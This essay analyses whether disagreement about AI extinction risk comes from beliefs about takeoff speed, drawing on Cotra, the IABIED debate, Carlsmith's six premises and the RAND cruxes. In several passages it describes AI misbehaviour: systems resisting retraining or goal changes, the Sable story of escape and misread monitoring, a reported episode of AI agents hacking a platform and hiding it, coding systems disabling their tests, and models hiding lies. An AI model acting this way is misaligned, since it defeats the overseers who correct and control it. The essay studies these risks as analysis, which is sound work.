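# Does takeoff speed explain disagreement about AI risk? Correlated beliefs and the problem of attribution

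## The disagreement, and the beliefs that come with a view on takeoff speed

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some put the probability above one half, some near one in ten, and some well below one in a hundred. People often explain the difference by takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI will go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Those who expect that change to take weeks see almost no time to find and correct mistakes, while those who expect a decade see a good deal.

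Two such people rarely differ only on takeoff speed. They usually also disagree about whether AI systems will behave well in situations unlike their training, whether those systems will pursue goals of their own, how much AI will speed up research, and how competently governments and companies will respond. Because these beliefs tend to come together, comparing two people's estimates does not show which belief explains the gap.

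### Three camps and their estimates

People in the field often state the risk as a single number, p(doom). Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Readers can therefore compare two estimates only if they know the outcome and date each one refers to.

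Pessimists think that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods will probably lead to catastrophe. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long researched how to keep powerful AI systems to the goals their makers intend. In a podcast interview described by Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he put the chance that humanity does not have ten years left at more than 50%. MIRI's leadership gave a higher figure in *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, where they put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments mount no aggressive policy response in the near term. That estimate has no end date and assumes that governments fail to act, whereas Soares, who does not think the outcome inevitable, was estimating the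 risk over ten years in which governments might still act.

Moderates take the danger seriously but think catastrophe less likely than not. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic; alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and rated the risk from present models as low, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He was worried about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all abilities, and said researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom journalists call a godfather of AI, gave 10% to 20% on CNN in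 August 2026, Scribner reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That outcome is broader than extinction, and he gave no date for it.

Sceptics put the danger very low, often below one percent this century. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, regards any estimate as a wild guess and thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted by Scribner. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record on short-range questions) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Those answers predate several generations of AI systems. In a newer survey,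 from May and June 2026, both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, as the institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, though a forecaster can expect serious harm and still doubt extinction.

Nobody calculated these numbers from data. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is reporting a gut feeling. MIRI quotes him as willing to tell governments 10% within twenty years, but also as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. The difference between one moderate's 10% and another's 25% therefore hardly needs explaining. The wider spread does, and it extends well beyond a few famous names. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter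 put it at 25% or more.

Takeoff speed is a candidate explanation mainly for the gap between pessimists and moderates. Soares and Hubinger are useful to compare because both were speaking of extinction within about ten years, both take seriously the possibility of superintelligence in that time, and neither sees an adequate plan for controlling it. Each gave only a lower bound on the probability of extinction. If each bound is near the real estimate, Soares's odds are about one to one and Hubinger's about one to nine. Since they agree on so much else, a ninefold difference in odds must come from disagreement about what happens once such systems exist, and one obvious possibility is that they disagree about how fast events would move.

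Sceptics disagree with both men at an earlier step. LeCun holds that today's large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that the question of takeoff is premature for anyone who thinks deep learning will hit such limits. Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive, describes another group of sceptics in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. They expect AI to automate research, but think this will speed research up only modestly, or merely keep it at its old pace, so that there is no takeoff. RAND analysts cited in International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* accept that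 a threat is possible, but argue that it would need four distinct capabilities and would build slowly enough for people to respond.

The sceptics' gap is also larger in odds. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one to 260, nearly thirty times longer than Hubinger's one to nine, even though their forecast covered most of a century and his covered a decade.

### What takeoff speed measures

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Sarma and colleagues give his ranges as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades to centuries for a slow one. His measure depends on the AI's capability, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory notices.

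Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by economic output. He called a takeoff slow if the economy completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The richest economies grow by roughly 2% a year, at which rate doubling takes about 35 years. So even people who expect a slow takeoff in his sense expect an upheaval that is extremely rapid by historical standards.

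Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. On Planned Obsolescence, she asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that does AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while batteries and spacecraft hardly improve. Then technologies that would have taken people centuries appear within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI needs robots and factories as well as software, to automate the physical side of making AI, so outsiders see signs of it early and the world becomes unrecognisable over years.

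Writers use the same labels for different speeds. Cotra's slow takeoff lasts years, which Bostrom would call moderate. A forecast can also be fast by one measure and slow by another. Suppose an analyst expects a laboratory to go from human-level AI to superintelligence in three months, but expects regulators, hospitals and manufacturers to take years to adopt the result. Her takeoff is quick in capability, near the short end of Bostrom's moderate range, but may well be slow in Christiano's sense, which is based on output. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination particularly worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until a company decided to release it.

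The gap between capability and output depends on how readily businesses can adopt AI. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says companies adopted computers slowly because they needed IT departments, security experts and special software. A sufficiently general AI, he argues, could do that work itself and train the staff. However, he considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap.

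People also measure takeoff from different starting points. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, has no settled meaning, and Cotra suspects that those who expect it within a year or two often have a weaker version in mind. Under that definition, AGI arrives sooner but takes longer to lead to superintelligence, so their takeoff looks slow. She adds that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect the starting point itself to come later.

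Each yardstick matters to AI risk for a different reason. Speed in capability determines how long developers have to test and correct their systems. MIRI's researchers argue that many alignment problems do not appear in weaker systems that are safe to experiment on, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. Speed in output affects how much warning the public gets. Speed in physical technology affects what an AI system, or the country that controls it, could do to everyone else. In Cotra's example, a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons.

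### Four companion beliefs

**Generalization** is whether abilities and trained good behaviour carry over to situations unlike those in training. If a system that masters one field soon masters most others, its capability jumps and takeoff is abrupt. The jump also takes the system outside the conditions in which its developers tested its behaviour. MIRI's researchers expect abilities to carry over and good behaviour not to, because they think training changes how a system acts on the surface without instilling the intended goals. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and even the first is open to question. Sarma and colleagues cite research which suggests that sudden jumps in the abilities of language models may be artefacts of strict right-or-wrong scoring, since performance climbs smoothly under a finer measure.

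**Agency** is whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own across time and situations. A short window between human-level and superhuman AI is most dangerous if a system is trying to exploit it. MIRI's researchers argue that solving problems over a long horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since a system must keep returning to its target despite obstacles. They also argue that such a system would treat human interference, or an attempt to change its goal, as another obstacle. Agency is linked to speed more directly as well, because a system that can run a research project alone for months needs the same persistence. A person who expects AI to automate research therefore has some reason to expect agency too.

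**AI-assisted research** is the use of AI to speed up research on making AI more capable and on making it safe. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on it, because they assume that AI will improve AI and that the improved AI will do the next round of work faster. People who doubt this loop point to hardware, data and theoretical insight as bottlenecks. According to Sarma and colleagues, some of them think a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence. Safety might keep up even in a fast takeoff if AI is as good at safety research as at capability research, but it falls behind if safety work depends on slow human judgement.

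**Institutions** are the governments, companies and other bodies that would have to respond. A fast takeoff gives them less time to react, which is the simplest reason for belief in a fast takeoff to go with pessimism about institutions. Institutions could also affect the speed, since a government that regulates early or a group of companies that agrees to wait could slow the takeoff. MIRI's "upward of 90%" already includes a belief about institutions, because it holds only if governments do little. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is pessimistic about companies because one that hesitates may see a rival carry on, the Financial Express reports. That reason would apply at almost any takeoff speed.

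### Four ways for two beliefs to go together

Sarma and colleagues sort experts on AI timelines into types that each combine several beliefs. Their "scaling maximalist" thinks incremental improvements to present designs will suffice, expects AI to spread rapidly through the economy, and expects AI-driven research to compress the takeoff. An expert who thinks a few targeted innovations are still missing typically expects a gradual takeoff. Sarma and colleagues present these as ideal types and say that individuals often hold hybrid views. Beliefs can become correlated across people in four ways.

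1. *Inference.* People derive one belief from the other. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon do most AI research may conclude that takeoff will be fast, and from the speed conclude that legislatures will act too late.

2. *Common cause.* A deeper belief produces both, and neither leads to the other. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that collects the field's recurring disputes, has separate headings for AI timelines, for the probability of doom and for research on agent design. One question stands under all three: the "intelligibility of intelligence", roughly whether intelligence has a simple core or is a large collection of tools and special adaptations. Under takeoff there is a close relative, whether intelligence has a "secret sauce". A person's view of what intelligence is could settle several of these disputes at once.

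3. *Shared definition.* The meaning of a word ties the beliefs together. The mild sense of AGI is an example, since it yields an early arrival and a long takeoff without any further opinion about the world. Again, if someone defines superintelligence as a system able to get its way against human opposition, then a fast takeoff to superintelligence includes agency from the start. The compiler of the wiki page credits David Manheim with the suggestion that some or even most of the field's disagreements might be confusions of this sort.

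4. *Shared community.* People pick up both beliefs from the same colleagues and the same writers, or seek out colleagues who already hold them. The beliefs then go together without any logical tie. Community does not settle everything, though. Sarma and colleagues remark that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

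A correlation in a survey cannot by itself distinguish these cases, which differ in what happens when a person changes her mind. Suppose a pessimist comes to believe that takeoff, measured by capability, will last ten years rather than ten weeks. If she expected institutions to fail because she expected a fast takeoff, she should now worry less about institutions. If a common cause, such as her view of intelligence, led to both her old view of speed and her fear of misaligned AI, the result depends on what persuaded her. News of a chip shortage would not change her view of intelligence, so her fear would remain, while a new view of intelligence would change both her fear and her view of speed. If she has only adopted a milder definition of AGI, her expectations about the future have not changed. And if she took her beliefs from her community, her other beliefs may not change.

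These cases matter for attribution, which means stating how much of the gap between two risk estimates is due to one belief. An attribution assumes that the belief is separable, meaning that a person can change it while her other beliefs stay fixed. Takeoff speed may be separable for one person and not for another, and several of the four sources can operate in the same person at once.

### What depends on the attribution

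Research priorities depend on which belief explains the disagreement. If views on takeoff speed account for most of the gap between pessimists and moderates, the most useful thing to measure is the share of AI research done by AI systems, the indicator Sarma and colleagues recommend for the dispute over takeoff. If views on generalization account for most of it, funding would do more good in tests of whether trained behaviour holds up in unfamiliar situations. If views on institutions do, funding would do more good in emergency planning and agreements between companies.

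Identifying the source of a disagreement also matters for debate. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion, and two people who argue about something else can agree on it without either changing their estimate of the risk. Cotra thinks takeoff speed has been at the heart of the disagreement all along. If she is right about Soares and Hubinger, debating whether AI systems will have goals would not address the main source of their disagreement. If she is wrong, they could agree on a curve for AI progress and still disagree about the risk as much as before. Calculating how much of the disagreement is due to speed does not automatically settle the matter, because the result can depend on which belief one changes first.

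Attributing a person's risk estimate to the right belief also helps determine which events should change it. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done, as Gioino recounts. The episode is evidence about agency and how well companies control their systems, but weak evidence about how long AI will take to get from human-level ability to far beyond it. A moderate who had counted on AI systems staying within their instructions therefore has good reason to revise her estimate, while one who had counted on a gradual takeoff has little. Soares drew some hope from the episode because the public had seen part of his argument borne out without, as far as anyone knows, lasting harm.

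Christiano's case is harder to interpret. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. In September 2026 he said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The article described him as a longstanding believer both that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. His newer statement could mean that he now expects a faster takeoff or that he has less confidence in safety work, depending on which belief explained his earlier view. His reputation as a gradualist doesn't show which explanation is right.

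## The view that takeoff speed is the main source of disagreement

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, which was online by mid-February 2026, Ajeya Cotra makes the most direct case that takeoff speed is the main source of disagreement. She recalls that a decade earlier, debates about existential risk from AI often centred on whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within twenty years. Now even people who think the risk is small often expect AGI within five or ten years, as worried people do, and some think it has already arrived.

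Cotra's explanation is that people are still arguing about dates, but now about how long AI will take to transform the world after AGI arrives. She suspects that many unworried people expect AGI very soon but expect a very long wait before anything dramatic follows, which amounts to expecting an extremely slow takeoff. She cites no survey, so the case for her explanation rests on how much it would explain.

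### One number and what follows from it

Cotra measures that later interval by how many years of progress in physical technology each calendar year will bring once AI does the intellectual work. A year of progress here means a year at the average pace of the past twenty years. She asks everyone to assume that AI reaches this point in mid-2028, so that they all answer the same question.

On the fast view, the number stays low for some months and then shoots up, far enough to bring molecular nanotechnology or a working copy of a human brain in a computer. On the slow view, it rises earlier and more gradually. Cotra suspects that most sceptics would give a number close to one. They expect AGI to keep growth in the richest economies at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps to raise it by half a percentage point, whereas people at the other extreme expect something like first contact with a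 far more advanced species.

From this number Cotra derives answers to questions that people usually debate separately. One is whether the first country to develop AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on everyone else. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader's advantage in weapons is then whatever progress it made in the last six months. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, the lead is worth two centuries. At 20 it is worth a decade, and at one it is worth half a year. (The figures are only examples.)

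The number matters for extinction in a similar way. To cause extinction and survive it, a hostile AI system would need a way to kill people and a way to keep itself running afterwards, since people operate the power stations and make the chips. Cotra imagines an engineered plague, followed by AI systems that move into self-replicating nanocomputers. Misaligned systems could do both if such technologies are months away. If the technologies are many decades away, the systems would depend on human labour in the meantime, and people would have time to notice the danger.

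A pause in AI development also becomes more valuable as the number rises. Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before having to deal with technology from 2200. Someone whose number is close to one would expect the same pause to delay a year or two of ordinary progress and prevent very little harm. The two could agree completely on how to weigh safety against growth and still support opposite policies.

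### Why a fast takeoff leaves one chance

Cotra's number describes what AI systems could do, not whether they would do harm. The argument that takeoff speed affects whether they would do harm depends on claims about alignment.

Engineers make complicated machines reliable largely by learning from their failures. MIRI describes present AI development the same way: developers try many approaches, learn from the ones that go wrong, and eventually get a system to work. This method works only if people can see and survive the failures and have enough time to apply each lesson before the next system arrives.

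A fast takeoff removes these conditions. While systems are weak, many of the problems that matter most for superintelligence do not appear. Then AI takes over the work of improving AI, and capability passes through the human range in less time than developers need for a single round of testing and correction. The first serious failure they see therefore comes from a system more capable than they are. If that system resists changes to its goal, as MIRI expects, they cannot repair it, so they needed to get the goal right the first time, without earlier practice.

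MIRI's researchers think AI will cross the human range quickly. They note that within a single year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They add that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects an even sharper jump, from a new kind of AI that nobody will have deployed before it takes over. But a fast takeoff does not require a jump. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. If those AI systems did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman successors in under a year.

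In a slow takeoff, developers can use the ordinary method of releasing imperfect systems, watching them misbehave and fixing the next version, so no single release has to be perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that a round of testing and correction takes six months, that the chance of a fatal mistake starts at 90%, and that each round removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A ten-week takeoff leaves no time for a complete round, so the risk stays at 90%. A two-year takeoff allows four rounds, which reduce the risk to 37%, and a ten-year takeoff allows twenty, which reduce it to about 1%. Someone who reasons this way could therefore reach a pessimist's estimate or one close to a sceptic's, depending only on the takeoff speed they expect.

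### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with present or foreseeable methods will kill everyone, and that governments should therefore halt the work worldwide. Critics and defenders of the book soon began to argue over whether its case depends on a fast takeoff. If it does, Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with the moderates who reviewed the book is largely about takeoff speed.

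Clara Collier argues that takeoff speed does explain disagreement about AI risk in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk. She worries about superintelligence herself and objects mainly to their certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She replies that this assumes a superintelligence so unlike present systems that nobody can learn anything useful from studying them. In her view, someone who expects continuous progress, even if it is fairly fast, should expect more than one shot. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She also doubts that the record supports fast takeoff. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and she thinks it has spent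 plenty of time there.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the same position at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He argues that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome even if capability grows relatively slowly. He points out that the authors deliberately based their AI takeover story on a system that cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed that the case does not need a "foom", the field's slang for runaway self-improvement, and wrote that reading Collier's objection was like watching someone argue with a phantom. Mowshowitz does think the authors are overconfident.

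In a comment under Harms's post, Collier conceded that "foom" had been the wrong word. She maintained that the argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it, and cited the takeover story, in which a company sets its AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable finds a way to change itself during training and a workable plan for escape, and its thoughts drift into a form that the company's monitoring tools misread. Another commenter answered that the difference is one of degree, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI models were already thinking about how to avoid retraining in 2024. Collier had also got a detail of Sable's reasoning wrong, because human engineers had built it to reason in something other than human language. A third commenter noted that her point survives the correction, because the story still has a sudden gain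 in capability that defeats the company's oversight. Harms is right that Sable takes control without first going through an intelligence explosion, but the company still has only one night to learn anything from it, as Collier argues.

Harms's second reply does not depend on the story. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. Space agencies already have a great deal of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect it, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Similarly, he says, work on weaker AI gives developers practice at a related and probably easier problem, but they still get only one attempt at the hard one. The practice may also mislead them. A system too weak to seize power gains nothing by planning to, so the first one capable of it could also be the first to put serious effort into deception.

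Collier replies that Harms makes his conclusion true by definition. A superintelligence defined as able to take over the world can do so, but a system can be superhuman without having that ability. Whether a takeover succeeds also depends on what people and other AI systems do to stop it. She thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AI surpasses human experts but still cannot defeat everyone. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that an AI system could design the necessary biological tools without a long series of physical experiments. If a slow takeoff keeps AI in that range for years, people can survive its failures and learn from them, which weakens the "only one chance" premise even if a last critical attempt remains.

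One commenter on Harms's post took this further and denied that there will be a critical attempt at all. He compared AI to genetically engineered people who become a little more capable with each generation and gradually take over companies and governments, with no moment when "the superhuman" arrives. Others answered that humanity could pass the point of no return long before anyone notices. As evidence, they noted that little stock-market value had depended on AI investment five years earlier, whereas participants in the same thread were already citing the loss of that value as a cost of banning AI development. This worry about institutions applies to a gradual takeoff at least as much as to a sudden one.

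The exchange brought the two sides closer together. Collier accepts that the chance of AI killing everyone is unacceptably high. A participant replying to her agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown this outcome to be certain, and Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. AI can therefore be very dangerous without a rapid takeoff, but Collier makes a good case that extinction is nearly certain only with something like one.

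They still disagree mostly about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Harms says that slowness helps only if the work people do on Monday to align AI systems is still relevant on Tuesday. In the invented example above, each round of correction removed a fifth of the remaining danger. If so little carries over that each round removes only a fiftieth, twenty rounds lower the risk only from 90% to about 60%. People already disagree about the evidence. In 2023 Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and raged at him when it failed. Collier notes that by 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. Harms replies that developers' methods still produce chatbots that feed users' delusions and coding systems that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass. Both may be right about the record,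 since developers can learn to prevent one kind of misbehaviour without learning to prevent the next.

### What the number already contains

Cotra's number can explain so much partly because it depends on so many other beliefs. To expect 400 years of progress per calendar year, a person has to think that AI can generalize well enough to master every field of science and that AI systems will rapidly design better successors. She also has to think that experiments and factories will not hold them back much, and that governments will let people build and test what the systems invent. Cotra stipulates that AI can do the intellectual work, which formally sets aside the first belief but not the others. One person might answer "two" because drug trials and building permits take years, while another gives the same answer because she doubts that software can improve itself for long. They would disagree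 about which events should change their answers.

By contrast, the number does not cover agency. Cotra asks whether *misaligned* AI systems could drive humanity extinct, which takes the misalignment for granted. Two people might both expect 400 years of progress per calendar year and disagree completely about whether AI systems will obey their makers. The one who thinks they will obey may be very afraid of the government that owns the systems but not of the systems themselves. The number therefore explains views on strategic advantage, where the danger lies in what a country could do with the technology, better than it explains estimates of extinction risk.

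Harms is also a difficult case for the thesis. He says slower progress would help and supports regulation to achieve it, but he expects catastrophe even if capability grows relatively slowly. If he is right about himself, convincing him that takeoff will be slow would not make him a moderate. His testimony isn't conclusive, because people often misjudge what would change their minds, and slow growth in capability could still mean very fast progress in physical technology. Still, his stated reasons concern alignment, which Cotra's number does not measure.

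Views on takeoff speed are also correlated with views on when AGI will arrive. Cotra acknowledges this, although she compares different takeoffs from the same starting date. Paul Christiano had argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a large effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) replied that this is true if the date of superintelligence is fixed, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later, and so expect AI's large effects later too.

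Suppose one person expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence six months later, while another expects AGI in 2035 and superintelligence five years later. The second person expects humanity to have eleven and a half more years to prepare, seven from the later arrival of AGI and four and a half from the slower takeoff. If the second person is calmer, takeoff speed is at most part of the reason. Cotra could reply that her thesis was always about timelines, since she says the disagreement is still "mostly about timelines", and that she only changed the endpoint from AGI to a transformed world. But then the length of the whole wait for a transformed world explains the disagreement, and takeoff is only part of that wait.

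Cotra's defenders can grant all of this and still find the number useful. A broad measure can predict what people will support even if it combines several causes. Someone who expects centuries of progress in a year has a strong reason to want a pause, whatever beliefs led her to expect it, while someone who expects AI not to speed up research has almost none. Collier makes a similar connection. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She argues that this policy follows from specific beliefs about AI, including that the danger will come from a single system that improves its own code and can't be countered by any other system. If she is right, asking people about takeoff would be a good way to predict their views on chip controls.

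A survey could test the claim by asking people for their number, their expected date for AGI and their view on slowing AI development, and then comparing people who gave the same date. If Cotra is right, the number should predict support for a slowdown much better than the date does. This should hold even among people who already take the danger seriously, though Harms and Collier give some reason to doubt it. The number would predict worst for people with unusual combinations of views, such as those who expect both a gradual takeoff and near-certain catastrophe. Even a good result would not help a funder decide whether to pay for research on robotics or on generalization, because people with opposite beliefs about each can give the same number.

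## The view that several separate premises carry the disagreement

Another way to find where two people disagree is to split the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe into steps, ask each person how likely each step is, and compare the answers. Takeoff speed is then one of several points on which people may disagree. The gap between a pessimist and a moderate might come from three or four modest differences, with no single belief explaining most of it.

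### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith applied this method in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he has in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

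His argument has six premises, and he estimated each on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
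| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The 40% for the fifth premise is Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It is not his overall probability of disempowerment.

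Suppose another reader accepts all of his numbers except two. She puts the third premise at 90%, because she thinks safe systems are very hard to build, and the fifth at 80%, because she doubts that people would regain control. Her total is 23%, four and a half times his. The third premise accounts for a factor of 2.25 and the fifth for a factor of two. He and she have no reason to argue about the other four premises.

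Carlsmith treats the figures as rough. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without saying in his note which premises had changed. Faster progress in AI could explain part of the increase, but even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 8%. He had probably also become more worried about a later step, or about routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out, and the new total does not show which.

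### Where takeoff speed enters

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about takeoff. He distinguishes five ideas that people often conflate: that capability will rise very quickly, that it will rise much faster than past trends suggest, that one group will end up far ahead, that AI-driven research will set off explosive growth in capability, and that a single system will repeatedly improve itself. He thinks these can make an important difference but assumes none of them, because people could lose control of AI even if all five were false. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. Many competing AI systems could leave humans in a similar position.

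Speed does affect his numbers. He gives the fifth premise 40% partly because he thinks a trillion dollars of damage need not grow into total disempowerment, especially in a slower takeoff, which gives the world more time to learn from failures.

Even so, he thinks it is too optimistic to rely on early failures to save us in a slow takeoff. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will make fewer visible mistakes whether or not anyone has corrected their goals, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some companies or governments will also continue despite the warnings, much as countries kept burning fossil fuels for decades after scientists agreed about climate change.

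Takeoff speed can raise the estimate only so far through these late premises. If a fast takeoff made the fourth and fifth premises certain and left the others unchanged, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to just under 20%. That is a large increase, but a person who accepted his first three numbers would still be a moderate, and would have to raise at least one of them to become a pessimist.

She might also raise the third because of takeoff speed, if she thinks developers need years of trial and error to learn to build safe systems. Her number for a premise about alignment would then depend partly on her view about speed, and the table would not show this.

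### Takeoff as one item on a longer list

In Issa Rice's *List of disagreements in AI safety*, takeoff is only one of several headings. Many of the questions under the heading on the probability of doom have no obvious connection with speed, such as whether companies will race to the bottom on safety and whether training will produce systems with hidden goals. But one question, how easy it would be to build an aligned AGI if people could already tell that existing AGIs were misaligned, assumes a continuous takeoff, so it doesn't matter to someone who expects a sudden one.

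Rice arranged the page so that the smaller questions in each section together answer the larger one above them. Rice also describes an alternative that would list only the cruxes, the smallest set of innermost questions whose answers settle all the others. Takeoff speed might not be a crux, because the page breaks it down into further questions, such as how many separate insights AGI requires and whether a small lead can become a large one. The cruxes might not be easy to test either. Rice complains that people in these debates keep returning to the same few examples, such as humans and chimpanzees or the Go program AlphaGo, and that the debates often seem to come down to intuition.

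Sarma and colleagues use a shorter list for a narrower purpose. They call a question a crux if different answers lead to different forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and they name three. The capability crux is whether larger versions of current designs will reach AGI. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would then transform the economy. The takeoff crux is how fast capability would keep rising, and whether outsiders could notice in time to respond.

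Different combinations of answers produce three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning needs new ideas, and some expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, while others expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic skeptics may agree with either group about the technology but expect businesses, regulators and factories to adopt it slowly, delaying the economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

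The cruxes do not combine freely, as Sarma and colleagues show in a summary headed "How Cruxes Generate Positions". Sceptics of deep learning can leave the takeoff crux open for now, while economic sceptics can combine a rapid takeoff in capability with slow diffusion. People also disagree about how closely diffusion follows takeoff. Those who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two will proceed at a similar pace, while those who expect a rapid one think their speeds could differ.

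The three archetypes explain differences over timelines better than differences over risk, because none of the cruxes concerns alignment. Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei as a scaling maximalist. Someone could share all his answers on the cruxes and think catastrophe nearly certain or less than one percent likely. The analysts synthesized the archetypes from published positions, in a report that language models largely drafted under human direction. The archetypes are useful for sorting arguments, but they do not show how many people hold each combination of answers.

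### What separate premises are good for

Researchers can test each premise separately. Sarma and colleagues suggest an indicator for each crux. For takeoff, it is the share of AI research done by AI systems; for capability, whether the next generation of much larger models copes with unfamiliar problems; and for diffusion, how deeply businesses build AI into their work. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can seek evidence for. One is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Evidence for that claim could be strong while evidence about disempowerment remained thin, and a single risk estimate would hide the difference.

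Some of the tests are hard to carry out. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the laboratories' own staff, who have reasons to emphasise it. Even sincere reports can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is still a reason to measure the effect instead of asking people.

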